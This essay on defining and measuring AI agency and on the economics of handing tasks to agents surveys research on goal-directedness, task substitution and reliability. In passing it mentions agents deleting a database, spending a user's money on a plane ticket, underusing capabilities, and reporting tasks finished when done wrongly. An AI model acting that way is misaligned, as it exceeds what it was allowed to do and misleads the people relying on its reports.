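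*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, while Newtonian physics gives the path directly. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The third is a game-playing computer, such as the part of AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short and predicts a lot.

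The usefulness of describing a system as having goals depends partly on who is predicting its behavior. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict AlphaGo's moves by working through its calculations, and might gain nothing from describing it as trying to win. Orseau and his co-authors accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

### Agents and devices on a grid

Their method compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* is a system described by the objective it optimises, with some allowance for mistakes. Let *D* be the probability that the device explanations, taken together, assign to the observed behaviour, and *A* the probability that the agent explanations assign to it. If both start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

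P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues tried this by moving a triangle along various paths on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the contents of the square in front of it, while under the agent explanation it heads for one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so the lower number means a better explanation.

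| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. For the clumsy path to the blue balloon, the odds are nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach just by reacting to walls. So a system can pursue a goal badly and still be quite clearly pursuing it. The method assigns a probability of 0.92 that the random path came from a device, but neither explanation fits that path well and the method has no third option.

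The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. On another path, the triangle went towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Agents with a single fixed goal explained this path worse than devices did (92.14 against 64.49, where lower is better). Agents that could occasionally change goals explained it far better (30.30).

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

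*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. For example, a firm that learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably set a different price. The paper contrasts this with definitions that consider only what a system actually does. Under those definitions, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe could pass for an agent with the goal of reducing the flow of water. The proposed definition excludes the rock because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

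One causal definition of decisions and goals separates what happens on one occasion from the *mechanisms* behind it, which are the rules by which each variable depends on others. A system's way of choosing is one of these mechanisms. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism responds to changes in another variable's mechanism, and if that response disappears once the decision no longer affects anything. The other variable counts as a goal, or *utility*, if the response remains even after the experimenter cuts off that variable's effects on anything else.

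Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

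and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn about this over many trials. A clockwork toy that always turns right makes a useful comparison.

| | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cheese after choosing right | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of cheese after choosing left | 30% | 70% |
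| Hungry mouse chooses | Right | Left |
| Clockwork toy chooses | Right | Right |

In the left-hand column, nobody could tell the mouse from the toy by watching them. They come apart only when the experimenter intervenes.

Further interventions can show what the mouse's goal is. If the ice changes so that *p* = 0.25, a hungry mouse also changes direction, because choosing left now usually takes it right. But if the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

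Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but a thermostat together with the process that created it is, which many people would find odd. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat still switches it on in a cold room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They say the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

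A language model's parameters are normally fixed after training too, but today's AI agents may still be able to adapt to changed consequences without retraining. What a model does also depends on its prompt, and an agent's prompt grows as it works. If a coding agent reads in a tool result that the usual test command now publishes the website, it may well run a different command. How reliably a given agent adapts this way would have to be tested.

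The same approach can reveal goals that nobody intended. One proposal for making recommendation systems safer is to reward them for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that they have no incentive to change what users want. Kenton and his co-authors point out that developers often build such a user model from past click data. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, that data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and, in turn, the system's policy. The system would therefore be adapting to how it influences people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

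### Predicting behaviour better than chance

Kenton's test gives a yes or no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a later paper involving two of the same researchers, introduces a measure of degree called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is roughly how much better an objective predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does.

The calculation starts with a candidate objective. For every level of success at it, from worst to best, there is a model of a system that reaches that level and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. This avoids assuming that only perfect systems have goals. The model that best predicts the real system provides the score:

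MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *m* ranges over the models, *d* is a decision, *s* is what the system observes before making it, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior.

In a simpler version of the mouse's grid, there is no ice, the mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. With natural logarithms, its average score is

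0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

and random guessing scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, so an 80 per cent success rate earns only about 28 per cent of the maximum. A mouse that chose at random would score zero.

A mouse that *avoided* the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because the objective predicts its behaviour equally well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such cases could get a minus sign, but they leave it out for simplicity.

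The measure has a more serious weakness, which the clockwork toy illustrates. On the icy grid, when the cheese is usually on the right, always turning right is the single best policy, so the toy scores the full 0.69 without responding to the cheese. MacDermott et al. acknowledge that their measure may not carry over to new circumstances, and suggest that applying it under interventions might fix this. Until someone does that, the causal test is the better guide to whether a system would keep pursuing the same thing if conditions changed.

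MEG is easiest to interpret as evidence that success is not accidental. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a 4-by-10 grid to a goal while wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. An optimal agent scored 37.8 for the intended objective when the goal was one square, but 18.9 when it covered four, because more policies do well at an easier task and success is then weaker evidence of a goal. Both scores are much higher than the mouse's, partly because MEG adds up over many decisions, so comparing scores between environments would be misleading.

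The choice of what to measure matters even more. Every system without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, since some objective always rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott's group therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would give little insight. Their method also requires running many different policies in the system's environment, and they warn that the calculation may become impractical for large problems.

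### How hard language models try

For language models, researchers have used a different measure that starts from a known goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They wanted to separate this from performance, which Shavit and colleagues had trouble doing for agenticness as a whole. Their formula is

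GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best result possible for something with the model's own abilities. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

The tasks took place in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error, so it needed several to get a good estimate. To find *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues had the same model estimate one block's height in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of choosing the two blocks that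 would look tallest with errors of that size.

A tower of two random blocks averages about 15 centimetres. If the simulated towers averaged 17 and the model's real ones 16.5, its score would be 1.5/2, or 0.75. (These last two averages are invented for illustration.)

Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either by just stating the arrangement or by actually building it. In the building version, a random action replaced the model's own 20 per cent of the time, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared in the updates. A final task combined measuring and building.

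Everitt's team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, produced text saying it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor arrangement without measuring again. Two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building an arrangement specified in advance, but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement.

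The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its abilities.

These models looked lazy, perhaps because developers had trained them to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge this possibility and say that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues nothing very consistently, or that training has given it objectives that compete with the user's. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and only the second would come close to the system having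 goals of its own.

A high goal-directedness score is not always desirable. Everitt et al. point out that many ethical principles require partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

The results are also old by the standards of the field, and come from a single toy environment with bare models. Reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer, were left out because they kept inventing the environment's responses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends the work with one language-model agent. It first tests capability, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. It then alters the environment and adds tasks with several goals. Harder tasks affected the agent's behaviour, as did goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. Changes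 that kept the difficulty the same did not disrupt it, nor did goals that were only steps towards another goal.

They also used probes, small programs designed to read particular information from a model's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned. All the behavioural tests share a weakness, because very different inner processes can produce the same actions, and probes could eventually help with this.

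### Agency and the observer's frame

All these tests require the observer to make some choices first. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable, and that nobody can measure a system's agency except relative to a frame of reference. They start from an existing account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does in pursuit of them. They then argue that each of these depends on a prior choice:

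- *Boundary.* Someone using a stick to feel the way might count the stick as part of themselves or as part of the surroundings. Important quantities, including which policy is optimal, can change with the boundary.
- *Source of action.* A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. But the formal way to decide this uses a causal model, and the answer depends on which variables the model contains.
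- *Goals.* Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. An extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals, has to rule out the silly cases.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that assigns an action to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts. It isn't adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

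Abel and his co-authors describe the argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. Much of it is still hard to dispute, and the people who designed the tests had already conceded a good deal of it. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller chooses. If a model of the mouse left out the cheese, for example, the mouse's position would appear to be its goal.

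The doubtful step is the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Some frames predict much better than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could choose frames by their power to predict or explain. Speed is also relative to a frame, but speed limits can still be enforced.

The objection affects any score for goal-directedness, which means little unless the researcher also states the system's boundary, the variables and the candidate goals. It has less force against the practical definition of an AI agent as a system that takes actions towards a given goal. The goal comes from outside the system, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour, and the boundary includes the model, its scaffold and its tools. Observers can still disagree about how well the system pursues the goal or how much choice it really has, but the way they frame it doesn't change the effects of its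 actions, such as the loss of a database it has deleted.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Many philosophers would say that even a system that passed every test might not be acting at all. In the standard theory, agency is the capacity for intentional action, and mental states such as goals explain that action. Donald Davidson, a philosopher closely associated with this tradition, held that a person acts for a reason when a desire and a suitable belief cause the action. For example, someone opens the fridge because they want milk and believe there is some inside. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, invokes this tradition.

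Computer scientists have long drawn a similar distinction. In 1995, as Bent recounts, Wooldridge and Jennings described a "weak" notion of agency that requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and some initiative. Their "stronger" notion adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

How much the tests bear on the mental-state account depends on what beliefs and desires are. Dennett holds that ascribing them to a system is justified if doing so predicts its behaviour well, and that there is no further fact about whether the system has them. If they are real inner causes, good predictions are not enough, as the clockwork toy shows. Kenton's test gives better evidence of such causes, because a mouse with beliefs about the cheese would be expected to change direction when those beliefs changed. But Kenton and his co-authors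 put "knew" in quotation marks when they write that an agent would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently. Probes give stronger evidence still, although finding information about a goal inside a model wouldn't prove that the information caused the action or amounted to a desire.

This dispute may matter a great deal for whether a system can lie, deserve blame or have interests of its own. It has little bearing on the practical definition, which includes nothing about a system's mind. The assistant that bought a plane ticket to Japan spent the user's money whether or not it believed anything.

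### Agency as a myth

Other critics regard AI agency as a myth that is convenient for the companies involved. They object that a sentence like "the agent deleted the database" leaves out everyone who made the deletion possible. Someone trained the model, someone else connected it to the database without requiring approval, and a third person may have told it to tidy up. If readers think of the agent as the one who did it, those people may find it easier to avoid responsibility.

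Chan and colleagues anticipated this and replied that recognising a system's agency doesn't absolve people of responsibility for the harm it causes or shift that responsibility to the system. If anything, a company that releases a system it can't fully control is more responsible, because it knew about the risk beforehand.

The reply succeeds against the claim that agency and human responsibility are incompatible, because employers can be responsible for what their staff do even though staff are agents. It works less well against the worry about language, because readers may shift the blame to the agent whatever the writer intended. That worry is a reason to name the developer, deployer or user alongside the agent when describing an incident. It doesn't count against the practical definition, which covers what a system does and leaves open who is responsible for it.

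## How an agent takes over part of a person's work

A job consists of tasks, and each task is a sequence of judgements and actions. For example, the University of Hong Kong's Centre for AI, Management and Organization describes how radiologists, who interpret medical scans, worked at iKang, a Chinese medical chain with about 400 of them. A radiologist selected a scan, went through it frame by frame, noted and documented anything abnormal, saved the scan and moved on to the next. A chief physician then examined the images together with the patient's other clinical information and prepared a final report.

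Deciding whether a shadow on a lung is abnormal is a judgement, and entering the decision in the record is an action. A program that only advises can make the judgement, but a person still has to make the entry. An AI agent with a tool for writing to the hospital's records can make the entry itself. A system that can make all the judgements in a task, and has the tools to take all the actions, can do the task in a person's place, which is called *substitution*. If the system only helps a person who still does the task, this is called *augmentation*.

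The argument applies to individual tasks, and most jobs contain many. An agent that read every scan perfectly would still not do the whole job of a radiologist who also teaches, supervises examinations and talks to other doctors. How much an agent changes a job depends on which tasks it takes over, how the job's tasks fit together and which ones remain.

### Chains of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe three ways to carry out a step of work. In a *manual* step, a person works without AI. In an *augmented* step, the AI produces the output and a person checks it. In an *automated* step, the output goes straight into the next AI step and nobody checks it on the way. Their example is a data scientist with five steps to complete:

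| Step | Who does it | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the business question | Person | Manual |
| 2. Find and fetch the data | AI | Automated |
| 3. Build the analysis | AI | Automated |
| 4. Draft a report | AI, then a person checks it | Augmented |
| 5. Present the findings | Person | Manual |

An agent does the middle steps, so the data scientist only has to define the question, check the report and present it. If they used a chatbot instead, they would see the output of each middle step when passing it to the next.

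Demirer and colleagues call steps 2 to 4 an AI chain. In their model, a person checks only the final output of a chain, so checking takes the same effort however long the chain is. This can make it worthwhile to give the AI a step that a person would do better. For example, the data scientist may be better than the AI at building the analysis in step 3, but taking that step back would split the chain, and someone would then have to check the data from step 2 as well. If the AI is reliable enough at step 3, leaving that step in the chain can take less effort overall.

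The assumption about checking won't hold for all work. A report takes about as long to read whether a person or an agent did the analysis, but if a number looks wrong, finding out why takes longer when nobody saw the analysis.

There is some evidence that people use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI could do with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Comparing similar steps across workflows, they found that people were more likely to use AI for a step if they also used it for the neighbouring ones. People used AI for a smaller share of the work when the steps suited to it were scattered. The main US database of occupations doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model generate it. They found similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had put in order. The results fit the theory but don't prove it, since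 some workflows may suit AI for other reasons that affect all their steps.

### Saved time, new skills and scale

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues predicted three main benefits of handing work to agents. People could save time on tasks they already know how to do. They could also complete tasks beyond their own skills, such as specialised programming, and one person could get many more actions done than before. Shavit and colleagues add the condition that the benefits must exceed the cost of setting up the agent and running it safely.

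An agent saves time mostly by doing the running and correcting that a chatbot leaves to its user. The second claim involves a different kind of substitution. Someone who can't program saves no programming time by using an agent, because they would never have written the code. The agent replaces a programmer they might have hired, or does work that would otherwise not have been done. This may be the most valuable use of an agent for that person, but they can't easily judge whether the code is any good.

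Shavit and colleagues give an example from radiology. A tool that only classifies images might make a radiologist slightly more efficient. A more agentic tool could also compile reports on the scans and ask patients basic follow-up questions without supervision, which could give the radiologist time for many more patients.

Later evidence makes the first half of this comparison less certain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a tool that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The tool only advised, yet monthly scans per radiologist nearly doubled, with no change in patient mortality. The tool may not have caused all of the increase, because diagnostic speed stayed about the same and total scans rose by only 16 per cent, which suggests that fewer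 radiologists were sharing the work.

The same study shows how augmentation can gradually move towards substitution. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. The tool or the radiologists may have improved, or the radiologists may have started to defer to the tool. They still made every decision, but if a doctor accepts nearly everything a tool suggests, most of the judgement comes from the tool.

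### The limit set by the remaining tasks

Suppose a job takes ten hours. An agent takes over six of them, and checking its work takes one. The person now works for five hours, four on the remaining tasks and one on checking, so output per hour of human work doubles. In general,

gain = *T* / (*T* − *a* + *c*)

where *T* is the original length of the job, *a* is the number of hours the agent takes over and *c* is the number of hours spent on checking.

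If checking took no time, the gain would be 10/4, or 2.5 times. A faster or cheaper agent can't raise this limit, because the other four hours still need a person. The gain can only rise further if the agent takes over more of the job or the person gets faster at the rest.

| Share of a ten-hour job taken over | Gain if checking is free | Gain if checking takes one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
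| 60% | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9 times |

At first, the tasks left to the person are the main limit. By the last row, checking the agent's work is the main limit, and handing over more of the job would achieve very little without a quicker way to check.

Radiology roughly matches the first row. Deena Mousa's article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. At that share, a system that read every image instantly and needed no checking would make radiologists at most 1.6 times as productive. One reader objected that the other 64 per cent included meals, as well as teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists don't do, and thought that a typical radiologist probably spends most of the day on images.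 If the true share were 60 per cent, the limit would be 2.5 times. In either case, the more agentic tool that Shavit and colleagues imagined would raise the limit, because it would also take over some of the work around the images.

The arrangement of the tasks also affects the gain, even when the agent does the same share of the job. If the agent's six hours form a single chain, one hour of checking may be enough. If they form three separate blocks that each need an hour of checking, the person works for seven hours and the gain falls to 1.4 times.

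In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 per cent. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, applies this to a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. The remaining work could expand to fill the day, as the lawyer spends longer on strategy and lower prices attract more clients. There might instead be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers doing it. Which happens depends largely on how much more legal work people want when it gets cheaper.

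### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

To analyse how technology takes over part of a person's work, economists usually use the task-based model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model has three main effects. *Displacement* happens when machines or software take over tasks that people used to do. The *productivity* effect counteracts displacement, because cheaper production can increase demand for the product and so for people to do the remaining tasks. *Reinstatement* happens when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

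The balance between displacement and productivity is easiest to see from an identity:

total wages = labour's share of value added × value added

Suppose a firm produces 100 units of value and pays 80 of them in wages. If automation cuts labour's share to 60 per cent, the firm would have to produce about 133 units to keep paying 80 in wages. If output rose to 120, a large gain in productivity, total wages would still fall to 72. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always reduces labour's share and may reduce the demand for labour even when it raises productivity, while new tasks always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour.

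Checking an agent's work is one such new task. The hour of checking in the ten-hour job is a cost to the employer, but also a small amount of new work for people. Gans gives a larger example, in which AI begins to read a hospital's images and someone has to monitor it. The hospital could give the monitoring to a radiologist who also consults with other doctors, or to a specialist. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) explains the trade-off. Keeping easy tasks in an expert's job uses expensive time, but splitting the work means the next person has to reconstruct what the last one did.

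The effect on pay and employment also depends on whether the agent takes over the harder or the easier part of a job. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on this question. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work may be mostly exceptions and conversations with clients. Fewer people can do that job, so pay may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part instead, more people can do what remains, and employment may rise while pay falls. The share of tasks that AI can do doesn't distinguish these cases.

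### When the quality of each task multiplies the others

The standard task-based approach treats the tasks in a job as largely separate, but in many jobs one bad task can ruin the rest. A well-argued contract is worth little if it names the wrong company. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, therefore multiply the qualities of the tasks together:

*Q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The name comes from a theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time and does a task better by spending longer on it. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

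*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the economist Alex Imas's blog, sets out a simple version in which quality is proportional to time. Suppose the worker divides the time equally between *n* tasks and achieves quality *q* on each. A machine then takes over *k* of them and does each one with quality *θ*. Some algebra shows that the product improves if

*θ* > *q* × ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*)

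For the ten-hour job, let *n* = 10 and *k* = 6, and ignore checking. The product then improves if the machine does its six tasks at more than about 54 per cent of the worker's quality, because the worker now has 2.5 times as long for each of the other four.

This is probably too optimistic. If the machine matched the worker's quality, the same formula would make the product about 39 (2.5⁴) times as good. A lawyer who spends 2.5 times as long on a contract doesn't usually make it 2.5 times as good, let alone multiply the value of everything else by that amount. The multiplication also works against automation, because if the machine's quality on any one task is zero, the product is worthless no matter what the worker does with the extra time.

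These objections don't refute the more general point that the worker in the ten-hour example can use the freed time to do more work or to do the same work better. Output per hour measures only the first. Automating part of a job can therefore also make the person doing it more valuable. Gans notes that this looks like augmentation for the occupation as a whole, even though it starts with a machine replacing a person at a particular task.

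Workers can't rely on this once few tasks are left. In a blog post, Imas compares two $10 million investments, each of which automates one task. In one job, 19 other tasks still need a person, so the employer has to keep paying someone. In the other, the automated task is the last one left, so the employer saves the whole salary. Imas therefore considers long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, more at risk than management consultants, although AI can already do more of a consultant's tasks. A worker could become steadily more valuable as automation advances and then lose the job when the last task is automated.

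### Who gains from advice and who gains from action

Whether AI can act or only advise also affects which people benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares the two cases in a model where people differ in how much they know. The less knowledgeable become workers, who take on problems, and the more knowledgeable become solvers, who help when workers get stuck. Autonomous AI can take either role, but AI that only advises can only be a solver.

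To illustrate the difference, suppose the AI can solve 85 per cent of problems, answering a question takes half as long as working on a problem, and a solved problem has a value of 1.

The first case is a novice who can't solve any problems alone. With advice-only AI, the novice asks for help every time and gets 85 per cent of problems solved. Computing power is plentiful in the model and this AI has no other use, so its advice is free and the novice earns 0.85 per problem. Autonomous AI with the same knowledge could be solving problems itself, so a unit of its time is worth 0.85. Each question takes half a unit, which costs the novice 0.425 and leaves only 0.425.

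An expert who can solve 95 per cent of problems earns about 1.33 by supporting autonomous AI workers, after paying for the AI, compared with 0.95 for working alone. The AI workers get stuck on 15 per cent of their problems, so one expert has time to support 1/(0.5 × 0.15), or about 13 of them. With the expert's help, each one solves 95 per cent of its problems instead of 85 per cent. Advice-only AI can't do the routine work for the expert, and may compete with the expert as an adviser.

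Ide and Talamàs prove a more general version of this result. The least knowledgeable people do best with AI that only gives advice, while the most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a rule that kept AI in an advisory role would reduce both inequality and output. If autonomous AI is fairly weak, novices can end up worse off than with no AI, because they compete with it for routine work and the best human experts stop supporting them and support the AI instead. Even the most knowledgeable people would lose from an AI that could solve every problem.

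Ide and Talamàs use this to explain why several studies have found that AI helps the least skilled workers most. Those studies tested AI that gave advice, so they are weak evidence about agents that do the work. The model also assumes that AI workers ask for help whenever they can't solve a problem, while a real agent may do a task wrongly and report that it has finished. An expert who had to look for such mistakes could not support 13 agents so easily.

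### Why a person often stays in the job

In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, the economist Ben Jones argues from the history of innovation that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can deal with. This is a reasonable lesson from the past, but the bottlenecks have different causes, and better models would remove some of them.

Unwritten knowledge used to be one of the main obstacles to automating work. People know a great deal that they can't put into rules, and ordinary software needs rules. Ide and Talamàs point out that modern AI learns from examples, so it can acquire some of this knowledge. Better models will probably acquire more. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image. A better model could learn to recognise staples, but it won't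 necessarily have the facts of a particular case. If only a colleague remembers a fact, the agent can't use it until someone writes it down or answers a question.

Work that requires physical presence is harder for software to take over. Ide and Talamàs give caregiving and construction as examples of manual work that also depends on unwritten knowledge, and say that robots with AI may be able to do it in future. A better language model could help plan a robot's movements, but someone would still have to build a robot that was safe and cheap enough. Driverless trucks already operate on some limited routes, so machines can take over some physical work.

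In other cases the agent may be able to do the task but not be allowed to. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for medical imaging software that assists a doctor and software that works alone. With assistive software, a licensed physician must read the scan and sign the record. The makers of autonomous software must show that it will refuse images it can't handle. IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous products the FDA has cleared, screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Better models would meet these standards more easily, but a regulator would still have to approve them, and a developer that retrains a model needs new approval.

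Radiology may therefore be a poor guide to less regulated work. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so a fall in demand might reduce their pay without reducing their number. It adds that people have fairly good job security if customers can't legally hire anyone else and any replacement would probably be sued. Most office workers don't have this protection. Social media companies, for example, could automate much of their moderation without a licensed professional's approval. According to Works in Progress, machines make 94 per cent of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram.

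A person or company also has to answer for mistakes. US malpractice insurers now often cover a diagnosis only if a licensed physician has reviewed it, and one insurer has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". More accurate models would lead to fewer claims and might persuade insurers to change their terms, but the software still couldn't pay damages. The need for someone to be liable doesn't always keep the original worker in the job, because a company can take on the liability instead. For example, the maker of IDx-DR promises to reimburse clinics for damages from the software's wrong classifications if the clinics followed the FDA's conditions.

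Finally, some people want to deal with a person. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* notes that before industrialisation it was hard to separate a product from whoever made it, such as the weaver of a shirt or the baker of a loaf. Better models could change the minds of patients who prefer a human doctor because they expect a better diagnosis, but a more accurate diagnosis won't help those who want another person to understand what they are going through. It is hard to say how much work this second kind of preference protects, and some customers would rather avoid people. Goldfarb, Gans and Agarwal's *Automation versus augmentation* describes how Almon Strowager, a nineteenth-century undertaker, discovered that a telephone operator was sending his customers' calls to her husband, a competitor. He and his colleagues then invented an automatic telephone switch.

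## When handing over a task pays

An agent that has the tools and permission to do a task may still not be worth using, because someone has to find and fix any mistakes it makes. Long tasks are the hardest to hand over because they contain more chances for error.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ:

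| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that fails at one step in a hundred will usually fail a hundred-step task, while one that fails at one step in a thousand will usually finish it. The difference would be hard to notice in a short demonstration.

An agent can get the same improvement by correcting itself. If it makes a mistake at 1 per cent of steps but repairs nine out of ten of these mistakes, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and it finishes the hundred-step task about 90 per cent of the time. The coding agent that reruns its tests after an edit works partly this way.

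Shavit and colleagues suggest testing an agent on each kind of subtask separately. For example, one company building an agent to troubleshoot cloud services wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. These tests help find the weak steps, but they don't show whether the agent can reliably chain the subtasks together. Shavit and colleagues see few better ways to check that than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use.

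### METR's time horizon

The steps in a real task are hard to count, so researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time.

To estimate it, METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, it relies mostly on expert estimates. It then runs an agent several times on each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve:

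P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

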